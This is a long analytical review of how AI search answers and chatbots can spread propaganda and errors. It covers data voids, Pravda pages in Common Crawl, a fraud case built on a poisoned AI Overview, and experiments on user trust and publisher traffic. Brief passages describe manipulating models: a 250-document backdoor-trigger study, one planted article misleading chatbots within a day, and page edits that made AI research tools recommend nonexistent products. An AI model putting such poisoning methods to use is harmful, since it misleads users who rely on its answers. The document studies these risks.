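The largest study found the lowest rate. For *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) built software that writes questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, then put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with the propaganda, even when the questions were about its themes, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), they attribute the higher rates in earlier studies mainly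 to those studies' small scale.

The selection of questions seems to explain the high rate better than small samples do, because small samples make a rate uncertain but don't by themselves make it too high. Someone reading about Ukraine should expect a rate closer to Greene and Shapiro's, while someone who has just seen a strange claim about an obscure village is closer to the situation GDI tested. Both results make sense if voids are the main weakness.

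### Whether models have learned the propaganda

Training data is harder to investigate, because companies rarely disclose it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. The archive contained 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

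The researchers tested whether Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B had memorised propaganda by giving it the opening of an article and letting it continue. It reproduced a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Recent News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta filters its data, so an archived page may never be used for training. The researchers couldn't test Pravda this way because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ended.

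DFRLab nevertheless writes that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. Each monthly crawl contains around 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 Pravda pages were in one crawl, they would make up one page in 50,000. They could still dominate a subject that few other pages mention, which would be a data void inside the training data. But a model that can finish an article from its first sentence won't necessarily state the article's claims as fact when answering a question.

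DFRLab also cites a 2025 study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. Those documents taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is much easier than teaching them a false claim about Ukraine that other reporting contradicts.

There is better evidence that state media in general can influence models through training. For *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, researchers gave a Llama 2 model extra training on Chinese state media or on ordinary web pages, then compared its answers with the original model's. One of the researchers writes on the website solomonmg that their 2026 *Nature* paper shows that state-controlled media in training data affects how models talk about politics. Newer models also complete memorised phrases at substantially higher rates than the ones in the paper. This influence doesn't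 require grooming, since governments wrote the material for their own citizens long before chatbots were trained on it.

Some developers already filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers excluded the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions. They also filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses competing views on them.

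### A football career on Instagram

A private person's life is often a data void, because nobody else writes about it. In August 2026, American prosecutors charged an Oregon man with fraud. According to *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the FBI alleges that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women in four states. He allegedly posed on social media as an injured American football player for the San Francisco 49ers, while the accomplice posed as his financial adviser. They met women through dating apps and persuaded them to put money, some of it borrowed, into fake investments.

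Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to court documents, his posts led search engines and AI to "occasionally" confirm that he was a 49ers player. He also posted screenshots of a Google AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team. The claim in the overview apparently came from his own posts, but he could present it as independent confirmation.

The court document doesn't show how many of the women saw such an answer, or whether any paid because of it. It also doesn't establish that he wrote the posts for Google to find, since they had an obvious human audience. But the women were right to check when they had doubts, and checking made the lie more convincing.

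The void in this case was incomplete. Probably no page said that this man was not a 49er, but the team publishes a list of its players. A search for his name would find his own claims, but a chatbot that also searched for the list could have caught the lie.

In 2026, a journalist showed that a single web article can be enough to mislead chatbots. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the journalist's account of spending 20 minutes on an article about technology reporters who excel at eating hot dogs, with a ranking based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, leading chatbots and Google were repeating the ranking. Although the title of Schneier's post refers to training data, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through search, since retraining a model takes much longer.

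Almost nothing else had been written about the subject, so the result is weak evidence about subjects with real competition. But research at Cornell Tech suggests that well-covered subjects are not always safe. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported in July 2026 that researchers there had got AI research tools to recommend nonexistent products by adding a few words to pages that the tools already relied on, and a page altered this way keeps whatever reputation it had.

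### Bing's defences

Microsoft relies first on ranking. Its quality and credibility score favours original reporting over unsourced copies, so a Pravda page should rank poorly when a better page is available.

Microsoft also penalises spam, by which it means attempts to trick the ranking system. Examples include stuffing pages with keywords, arranging artificial links, and showing a search engine different content from what visitors see. Bing can demote an offending site or remove it from the index. Microsoft uses threat intelligence from its Threat Analysis Center, which tracks influence operations, and from outside fact-checkers and researchers, who pass on early signs such as new narratives or hashtags.

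Microsoft's *Report September 2025* (2025) says that targeted changes to ranking often work better than removing pages, and rates the remaining risks most relevant to disinformation as "Low". It covers the first half of 2025, including the day when Copilot cited the Pravda network in 27% of its answers to Alyukov and colleagues. Their questions were unusual, and they may have used Microsoft's separate chatbot instead of the one on Bing's results page. Even so, Viginum had publicly identified the network more than a year earlier.

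Microsoft publishes no figures that would settle the matter. It says it is "not feasible" to distinguish ordinary spam tactics from the same tactics used for disinformation, so it doesn't report how much spam it acts against. This is reasonable, because keyword stuffing looks the same whether the page sells pills or spreads propaganda. But Microsoft doesn't need to infer the purpose of a site that its own analysts or a government have already linked to a disinformation operation. It could report how often Bing's generated answers cite those sites.

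### Ranking when every page is bad

A search engine can protect readers from large amounts of propaganda by ranking good pages first, but if none exist, it can only choose the least bad page. Some searches have almost no good pages to rank, such as those in the NPR and NewsGuard test where every relevant link repeated the falsehood.

Removing the bad pages doesn't solve the problem either. Golebiewski and boyd warned in 2018 that new malicious pages would replace them unless someone supplied better ones. GDI tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Material from those sites turned up in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

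One reason may be that other sites carry them too. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders judged 2,183 pages that Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo returned in January 2024 for searches about 20 Kremlin narratives. They found that 18% supported the narrative. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of these because mainstream outlets had published them as well. Some of the narratives are matters of opinion, such as whether the United States seeks global dominance, so an outlet could agree without having been fooled. Language models that processed the pages' text did better than the list, though the smaller ones often misclassified pages that discussed a narrative as endorsing it.

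Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can use the credibility score as a minimum standard as well as to order pages, and decline to answer if no page meets it. Copilot Search can already withhold answers, though Microsoft doesn't say how often it does so in a void. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines pass a warning about the void to the chatbot. Google has shown such warnings to its users, but inconsistently.

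A strict minimum would also suppress true information found only on obscure pages, such as the opening hours of a shop in Harrold-Oklaunion. For more important claims, Claude's answer about Volnoye is a better example than silence, because it made clear who was making the claim and that nobody independent had confirmed it.

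## What readers believe and check

A chatbot's false statement about a village like Volnoye does harm only if someone sees it, believes it, fails to check it and then acts on it. Researchers have measured each of these steps, but rarely all of them in the same people.

### Who sees the answers

In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app record the pages they visited. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that 58% of them ran at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Overall, 18% of searches produced a summary, ranging from 8% of searches with one or two words to 53% of those with ten or more. Li and Aral ran thousands of real queries for *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), and Google showed a summary for 51% of those about health and 5% of those about shopping.

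Summaries mostly appear when people want to find something out. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the subject and depend more on the answer. If so, the summaries reach the readers least likely to notice a mistake.

### How often people follow the links

People in the Pew study clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with a summary (26% versus 16%).

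The 1% figure for clicks on a summary's sources is probably a little low. Pew collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, when some of the summaries had changed, and recorded at most three sources for each. If someone clicked a fourth source, Pew might have counted the click as a visit to an unrelated site. Even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be only 3%.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so the summaries seem to cause much of the drop from 15% to 8%. The drop may also partly reflect the kinds of search that produce summaries. Someone who types the name of a shop intends to click on its website, and such searches rarely produce a summary.

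A click is also an imperfect sign of checking. People may open a page just to read more, and they may check a summary by running another search instead. Many answers aren't worth checking. Even without a summary, people didn't click any result in about 85% of visits, so many must have been relying on headlines and snippets already.

### Whether links make people more trusting

Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, but the researchers told some participants that the text was ordinary search results. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score on a seven-point scale.

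Adding links raised trust by 0.091 points. Replacing one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one made no detectable difference. Li and Aral conclude that a "veneer of rigor" creates trust even when the references are bad.

The effect of adding links is well established but small, at less than a tenth of a point. The evidence on bad links is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only one link in an answer was bad, so participants had to open that link to notice. Five of the seven questions in this comparison used a broken link. Only two used an irrelevant page, which is closer to the usual problem with AI Overviews. For irrelevant pages, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.14 points to a rise of 0.12, so the experiment might have missed an effect large enough to cancel the whole benefit of having links.

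Telling people that AI had written the text lowered their trust by only 0.043 points, and this result did not hold in one of the researchers' checks. Labeling a summary as AI-written is therefore unlikely to make readers much more careful.

### One-sided summaries

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI answers change people's minds, which is not quite the same as whether people trust them. (This is a different Xu from the one who measured AI Overviews.) The researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, which drew on those results but mentioned only the benefits or only the harms.

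| Change compared with no summary, in standard deviations | Benefits only | Harms only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use it | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for policies in favour of it | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would move an average person to about the 60th percentile. That is a noticeable effect for one short paragraph, especially since everything in the summary was also elsewhere on the page. But the paper's claim that summaries changed intentions and policy support is too broad, because only the summaries about harms clearly did.

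Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but did not detectably strengthen its effect on intentions or policy support.

### False answers to medical questions

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave people deliberately wrong summaries. They asked 261 people one of three questions: whether melatonin helps with jet lag, traction with lower back pain, or antioxidants with female subfertility. According to reviews by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, only melatonin helps. Participants could search freely and open real pages before answering.

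| Search page | People | Answered correctly | Opened at least one result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links only | 88 | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Links and a false summary | 81 | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Links, a false summary and a coaching chatbot | 92 | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The false summary lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 37) but did not make people less confident in their answers. Participants who opened a result were right more often than those who didn't (62% versus 40%). However, they chose whether to open one, and more careful people may both open more pages and answer better.

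The results for melatonin are more reassuring. Of the 85 people asked about it, only nine answered incorrectly, although about two-thirds of the participants had a page designed to give a false summary. Even if the false summary misled all nine, they were fewer than one in five of the people who could have seen it. Many participants had probably heard that melatonin helps with jet lag. Most people answered incorrectly about the other two treatments, for which the false claim was that the treatment worked. People seem more willing to believe that kind of claim. When participants clicked on a snippet that gave only a yes or only a no, they chose a yes 97% of the time.

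### Choosing a car with a wrong answer

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence about whether people act on errors. In each of five rounds, 90 participants chose a delivery vehicle by comparing two cars and picking the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing, and others used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5.

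In the first four rounds, the chatbot was usually right, and its users chose correctly about as often as people using ordinary search (95% versus 92%). Over the whole experiment, chatbot users took 1.6 minutes a round, compared with 3.4 for the others. The fifth round included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the chatbot often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. In that round, only 47% of chatbot users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

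Of the 51 chatbot users behind that 47%, the 24 who received a correct answer all chose the right car, and the 27 who received a wrong answer all chose the wrong one. Nobody searched again after seeing that a large vehicle supposedly had very little room. Chatbot users rated their results as reliable as the comparison group did, so they apparently didn't realise anything was wrong.

The experiment took place in spring 2023 with a chatbot that neither searched the web nor cited sources. A modern search chatbot would probably make this mistake less often and would give users sources to check. Participants were also paid $4 however well they chose, and people spending their own money on a car would presumably be more careful. Still, the result shows that people can rely completely on an answer when nothing about it looks doubtful.

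### Marking the doubtful parts

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured numbers in the chatbot's answers red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. One group also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the difficult question, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both.

The colours worked mainly by getting people to search again. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports on people who began by asking for the whole comparison. All 19 who saw no colours received a wrong answer, and 2 of them asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 15 of the 31 who saw colours.

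Two features of the design made success easier than it would be in practice. First, the researchers chose an error about which the model was uncertain, so the red marks appeared in the right place. A model that relies on an outdated page from a company's own website may be confident in its mistake, and then no red mark would appear. Second, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements after the first query, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer, which Bing Chat's users in Hesse could not have counted on.

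Li and Aral also tested colours that marked confidence, and these lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. They describe this as a general effect of showing uncertainty, but trust was 0.338 points lower when an answer had only low-confidence marks than when it had both high- and low-confidence marks. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the fall came from answers with only low-confidence marks.

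A useful warning makes people doubt false statements while still believing true ones, so lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement. The vehicle experiment could show whether a warning did this because each choice had a right answer, whereas Li and Aral measured only how much people trusted the text.

Coaching has less evidence behind it. Bink and colleagues added a chatbot that was meant to teach people to evaluate sources and, by design, did not answer the medical question itself. People who had it did 9 percentage points better than those with the false summary alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points worse to 24 points better. They spent an average of three minutes talking to it and opened fewer search results. One participant told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Agnoli and colleagues recommend teaching people about AI Overviews, which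 may be worthwhile, but a lesson in the middle of a search seems a poor way to do it.

### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Outside an experiment, people may ask a doctor, see a news report, or already know the answer, as many apparently did with melatonin. Xu, Dash and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after people had looked at a page they couldn't click on. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation might disappear by the following week, or grow if someone sees similar summaries repeatedly, but a single session can't show either.

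A third of the people who had only links, with no chatbot, also gave the wrong medical answer. Relying on AI helps when the AI is right. In a fact-checking task in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI always gave the correct answer, and people's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 80.0%.

These are good reasons not to convert an error rate into a number of misled people. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery do not do this with their own figures, and they list whether readers believe the errors as a question they could not answer. But these reasons apply less to practical details, such as a registration deadline, than to political opinions, because a voter may have no prior belief about the deadline.

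### What it would take to show an effect on an election

None of these experiments measured whether people voted. To show that a chatbot's errors kept people from voting, researchers would need to know which answers people received, compare those people with similar people who did not receive those answers, and check who voted. The cleanest design would hide generated answers from a random half of a large group.

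A study would need a very large group to detect whether chatbot errors lower turnout. Suppose that 5.9% of answers about voting contain an error that could make someone lose their vote, as in the October 2026 test of seven AI products, and that one in ten people who receive such an answer fail to vote because of it. Turnout among those who ask would fall by about 0.6 percentage points. With turnout near 60%, the study would need about 108,000 people in each half of the group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

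Changing the result is harder still, because both sides lose votes. In a contest between two candidates with a million voters, a fifth of whom ask a chatbot, about 1,200 votes would be lost under these assumptions. If 60% of them would have gone to the same candidate, that candidate would lose about 240 more votes than the other. False claims about one candidate could have a larger effect because they shift votes in one direction, but researchers would also have to separate the chatbot's influence from that of everyone else repeating the claim.

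Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run experiments on the design of their live products, and doubt that the companies would publish the results. Outsiders could still recruit volunteers and hide the answers in the volunteers' browsers, as Microsoft's extension does for Bing. But it would be difficult to find more than 200,000 people who plan to ask a chatbot how to vote.

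## Effects on publishers and on the supply of reliable information

Two researchers hid AI summaries from a random group of Google users to measure how the summaries affect other websites. Their results bear on the argument that summaries cause long-term harm by reducing visits to the pages they draw on, and therefore publishers' revenue. According to this argument, publishers then do less reporting, which leaves more data voids and gives chatbots worse pages to answer from. Xu and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop as something to watch, but did not measure it.

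| Step | Best evidence | Does it show cause and effect? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries reduce visits | A randomised experiment | Yes |
| Fewer visits reduce revenue | Counts of adverts on cited pages, and publishers' own figures | Almost automatic for advertising, but the amounts are uncertain |
| Less revenue reduces reporting | Individual companies, and a study of Wikipedia editing | Only weakly |
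| Less reporting creates data voids | No direct measurement | No, this is conjecture |
| Data voids make answers worse | Tests of chatbots on thinly covered subjects | Partly |

### What happens to clicks when the summary disappears

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in early 2026. For 396 of them, chosen at random, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

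Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 clicked by people for whom the extension hid it. The share of searches that led to no outside website was a third higher with the summary (72%) than without it (54%). According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a revision in June 2026 changed the reduction in clicks to 39.8% and the increase in searches that led to no outside website to 34.5%. When Google produced no summary, the extension had nothing to hide and the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference on the other searches.

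The loss across all searches is smaller. The average person who saw summaries made about 51 clicks on outside websites in two weeks, and would have made about 7.6 more without them. Websites as a whole therefore lost about 13% of their clicks from Google, and would lose more if Google showed summaries on more searches.

Nearly all of the loss in clicks came from summaries at the top of the page. When the summary appeared lower down, people clicked 0.68 results on average with it and 0.69 without it. Moving every summary down the page might not prevent the loss, however, because Google chooses the position and may put summaries lower on searches where people want to visit a website anyway.

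Summaries didn't make people any happier with Google. At the end of the two weeks, the groups with and without them gave the same average scores, 4.0 or 4.1 out of 5, for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The questions were about Google in general, so occasionally saving a click might not have changed anyone's score. Still, if the summaries were a great convenience, the group without them should have given lower scores.

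The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode whenever they searched. They clicked 0.36 outside links per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google, and rated AI Mode only 2.9 to 3.2. But many left the study early or installed software to get around the change, so the people who stayed may not be typical.

### Wikipedia's loss, revised from 15% to 5%

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Wikipedia to study the same question without an experiment. AI Overviews reached American users in the spring of 2024, before users in most other countries. If summaries take visits from Wikipedia, its English articles should have lost more readers than the same articles in other languages.

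The April 2026 version of the paper reported that English articles lost about 15% of their daily views relative to Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese ones. Other researchers have cited this figure, but it is out of date. A later revision, which counts only visits from search engines, puts the loss at 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French.

Much of the original 15% seems to come from comparing numbers of views instead of percentages. The average English article went from 1,458 views a day to 1,216, a loss of 242. In the other four languages combined, the average article went from about 153 to 133, a loss of about 21. The difference between the two losses is 221 views, or 15% of the initial English figure. But in percentage terms, the English articles lost 17% and the others 14%, so English traffic fell only about 3.5% further than the rest. The revised version compares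 proportional changes, and its result is much closer to 3.5%.

A loss of 5% is still about 100 million search visits a month. It doesn't conflict with the 38% from the experiment, because many people who read the English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Google shows summaries on only some searches. The size of the loss is uncertain. A comparison with Japanese over a shorter period gives 16.5%, and the German and French results would no longer be statistically significant if an unrelated change after the rollout had been half as large as the largest one before the rollout.

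Search engines don't always reduce visits to the sites whose material they use. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that visits to Spanish publishers fell after Google News closed in Spain in 2014, which suggests the service had been sending them readers. A headline on Google News gives people a reason to open the article, but a summary may tell them all they wanted to know.

### Google's account of its traffic

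Google says its AI features have not reduced the traffic it sends to the web. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, wrote that total clicks on unpaid results had been "relatively stable year-over-year". 9to5Google noted that the company gave no specific internal figures. A week earlier, CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) had reported an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that worldwide search traffic had fallen by 15% in a year.

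Google's statement and the experiment could both be right. As PPC Land points out, total clicks can hold steady while clicks per search fall, if people search more. Searches would have to grow by about 15% to make up for a 13% loss. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in how often people searched, and their count of lost clicks already reflects any change during the study. But the two-week study was too short to show whether people gradually start asking Google questions they would not have asked before, which is the company's explanation. A stable total could also include large gains for some websites and large losses for others.

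Google also says that the average quality of clicks has risen. Agarwal and Sen report in a later article about their experiment that people who clicked through to a website stayed about as long, and left immediately about as often, whether or not they had seen summaries. Links inside the summaries supplied about 8% of all clicks. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026) reports, from an analysis of people's web browsing, that people clicked on cited sources in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Being cited in a summary therefore does little to make up for losing a place at the top of the results.

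### What a lost visit is worth

Xu and colleagues found visible advertising on 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited. They counted links to social media and video sites as having no adverts because their software didn't open those links. Leaving them out raises the share to 59%. The rate was highest for hobbies, at 63%, and only 28% for health. Sites without adverts may still need visitors to sell subscriptions or products.

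A page earns nothing from its adverts if nobody opens it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns between $9 and $31 per thousand page views, so losing a million views a month would cost it between $9,000 and $31,000 a month.

Agarwal and Sen did not find longer average visits among people who saw summaries, which suggests that the lost visits were about as valuable as the rest. If the lost visits had been the least valuable ones, from people who would have glanced at the page and left, the remaining visits should have been longer on average.

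The effect on a publisher's income depends on how much it relies on Google and advertising. A newspaper that gets half its visits from Google and 60% of its revenue from advertising would lose about 4% of its revenue if its Google visits fell by 13%. A travel blog that depends entirely on Google and advertising, and covers subjects for which searches nearly always produce a summary, might lose 38%. A modest average loss could therefore put some websites out of business.

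Publishers' own figures are mostly worse than the experiment would predict. In a survey of premium publishers cited by Xu and colleagues, the median publisher had 10% fewer visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue. The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Summaries could plausibly explain the survey result, but the other two losses are much larger than a summary's average effect on clicks. Changes in Google's ranking, or in what people search for, may have contributed. Reporters also tend to write about the worst cases.

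Google's advertising income is better protected. Agarwal and Sen detected no change in clicks on sponsored links, though they couldn't rule out a small one.

### Whether less money means less journalism

Some companies have connected job cuts to lost search traffic. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Business Insider lost 55% of its traffic from unpaid search results between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the "decimation of search traffic".

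AI Overviews can't explain all of Business Insider's loss, since Google introduced them in the United States only in May 2024, two years into that period. That matters less here, because a publisher that loses search traffic has to save money whatever caused the loss. But the 21% covers staff in general and doesn't show how much less the remaining journalists published or which subjects they dropped. A better test would count original stories before and after the summaries were introduced, and compare publishers that relied heavily on searches with summaries to similar ones that did not.

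Wikipedia offers some evidence about unpaid writers. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that did not. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, newly created, popular articles that resembled its output lost more views and more editing than the others.

This is the closest anyone has come to showing that AI answers reduce the supply of information as well as the demand for it. However, it concerns a chatbot that could not yet search the web, and the two groups of articles may have differed in other ways. Articles that are edited less are also not necessarily less reliable. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that Wikipedia's volunteers may write less if fewer people read their work, but they didn't estimate the effect.

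### Which subjects would lose coverage

Whether a cut in reporting creates a data void depends on who else covers the subject. Search engines can still find a football result if one of the ten websites reporting it closes, but if a town's only newspaper closes, there may be no independent account of what its council does.

Stories about a small council probably never drew many visits from Google, so summaries can't take many away. But summaries could still reduce the money available for these stories if newspapers fund them with revenue from more popular pages, such as recipes or television listings, which summaries easily replace. This is plausible, but none of the traffic studies tracked whether revenue from one kind of page pays for another.

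Chatbots could also lose good sources even if no publisher cuts staff. Agarwal and Sen point out that AI answers may get worse if high-quality publishers withhold their work from AI systems. A single publisher gains little by doing this, because Google can write the summary from other sites' pages and the reader still doesn't click. But if many publishers did it, chatbots would lose access to journalism that people could still read.

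There is better evidence that gaps in reliable information lead to bad answers. Language models, for instance, were more likely to reject fabrications from influence operations if a fact-checker had debunked them. Xu and colleagues expect worse sources to make summaries less faithful to the pages they cite, but in their own data, source quality was largely independent of how well the cited pages supported the summaries. A summary can accurately represent a bad page, so the more likely harm is that more statements would be false even though the cited pages support them.

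If the whole argument is right, answers should get worse first on local and specialised subjects, while answers about national politics and football stay much the same. Researchers could test this by asking the same kinds of question every year. Better models might hide the effect for a while, so researchers would also have to ask an old model new questions.

### Machine-written pages among the sources

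A machine-written page costs almost nothing to produce, so it can stay online with far less traffic than a newspaper needs to stay in business. If chatbots cite such pages, they may repeat another language model's errors.

In their audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to four chatbots through their public websites. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them and ran it through Pangram, a program trained to tell human writing from machine writing. Pangram rated 3,056 of these pages, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be machine-written. The researchers left out another 283 that Pangram rated as only possibly machine-written.

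| Chatbot | Cited pages that Pangram rated as machine-written | Concentration of citations (0 = even, 1 = all on one website) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 27.8% | 0.49 |
| Gemini | 14.7% | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 9.4% | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% | 0.65 |

The percentages are not perfectly comparable, because ChatGPT's seems to include pages whose text the researchers could not extract. Its rate would be higher without them. Copilot would still come first, because even if people wrote every page the software couldn't read, the flagged pages would make up 27% of everything it cited.

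Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 200 texts that people had written before 2022, and it flagged none. With a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 1.5%, which would reduce the 16% to about 15%. Missed pages are probably a bigger problem. On 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as machine-written, Pangram failed to flag 31%. If it missed the same share of the machine-written pages that chatbots cited, the true figure would be about 23%.

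The false alarm rate may be higher on ordinary web pages than on those 200 texts, which were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles. People now use AI to correct their grammar or translate their work, and a detector may not distinguish the result from text written entirely by AI. Some of the flagged pages came from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, where a scientist might have used AI to polish a report of genuine research. The researchers checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none, so they could not confirm the detector's results that way.

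The audit also did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate. It shows that chatbots often cite text that a machine probably wrote, but not that this makes their answers worse. The closest thing to a closed loop was factually.co, a website that describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and says it isn't perfect. The chatbots cited 28 of its pages that Pangram had flagged. If one of those pages contained an error, a chatbot could repeat the error and cite the page, and someone could then publish the chatbot's answer on another page. A reader who found both pages might mistake them for independent sources.

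### Concentration and the missing regions

The audit found that the chatbots' citations were only moderately concentrated among a few websites. The 25 most-cited websites, out of 7,675, received 23.8% of the citations, and few of those 25 were news outlets. Wikipedia was cited most often, followed by PubMed Central. 59% of the websites were cited only once.

Spreading citations more widely isn't necessarily an improvement. Of the machine-written pages, 97% were outside the top 25 websites, and Copilot, whose citations were the least concentrated, cited the most machine-written pages. With only four chatbots, that could be a coincidence, but a system that cites more obscure websites has more chances to pick a bad one.

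For news, the best evidence that chatbots draw on a narrow range of sources comes from Timothy Koskie's study of Copilot, described in the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026). Koskie collected 434 news summaries that Copilot wrote for a user in Australia. Only about a fifth linked to Australian media, and more than half of the most-cited websites were American. When Copilot did cite Australian outlets, it favoured a handful of dominant ones. It rarely mentioned the country's regions and almost never named the journalists.

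According to snurb.info, Koskie entered seven prompts that Copilot had suggested, twice a day for 30 days. This is a reasonable way to find out what Microsoft steers Australians towards. But the prompts had a global focus. One was "what are the top global news stories today", and a good answer might well cite no Australian newspaper. The results don't show what Copilot would do if someone in Dubbo asked about the local hospital. The study also didn't compare Copilot's links with Bing's ordinary results for the same questions, which would have shown whether the chatbot had made an existing imbalance worse.

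The study is also getting old, since the research dates from 2024 (Birmingham, 2026, *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds*). Koskie warns that wider use of such tools will almost certainly create more "news deserts", places without local reporting (Meade, 2026, *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows*). This prediction depends on effects on visits, income and reporters, where the evidence is weakest, and the study counted only links.

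### Errors under a publisher's name

A chatbot can harm a publisher by misrepresenting it as well as by leaving it out. When Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to *Le Point*, a reader could reasonably have concluded that the magazine had printed Russian propaganda. A chatbot can also distort what an outlet did publish, as the European broadcasters found when they checked direct quotations. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT's search feature that found confident misattribution in most of the cases tested.

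When a chatbot misquotes a publisher, the publisher has few ways to correct the error. It can complain about a misquotation printed in a rival newspaper, but a chatbot's answer appears on one person's screen and may be different the next time somebody asks, so the publisher may never learn of it. A link to the original article helps only the few readers who open it.

It is unclear how much trust publishers lose this way. Li and Aral found that links made people trust an answer slightly more, but they did not study how a bad answer affected people's opinion of the linked outlet. Readers might blame the chatbot instead, especially if they have caught it making mistakes before. To find out, researchers could show people an answer containing an error, name a real news outlet as the source for half of them, reveal the error to everyone, and then ask how much they trust the outlet.

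## Who is responsible for a false answer

If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, that person can ask the company to correct the answer and, if that fails, go to court. The outcome will probably depend on whose statement the answer is. A newspaper is responsible for what it prints, including accusations it repeats from others, while a search engine is responsible for much less because it only shows people where to find what others have written.

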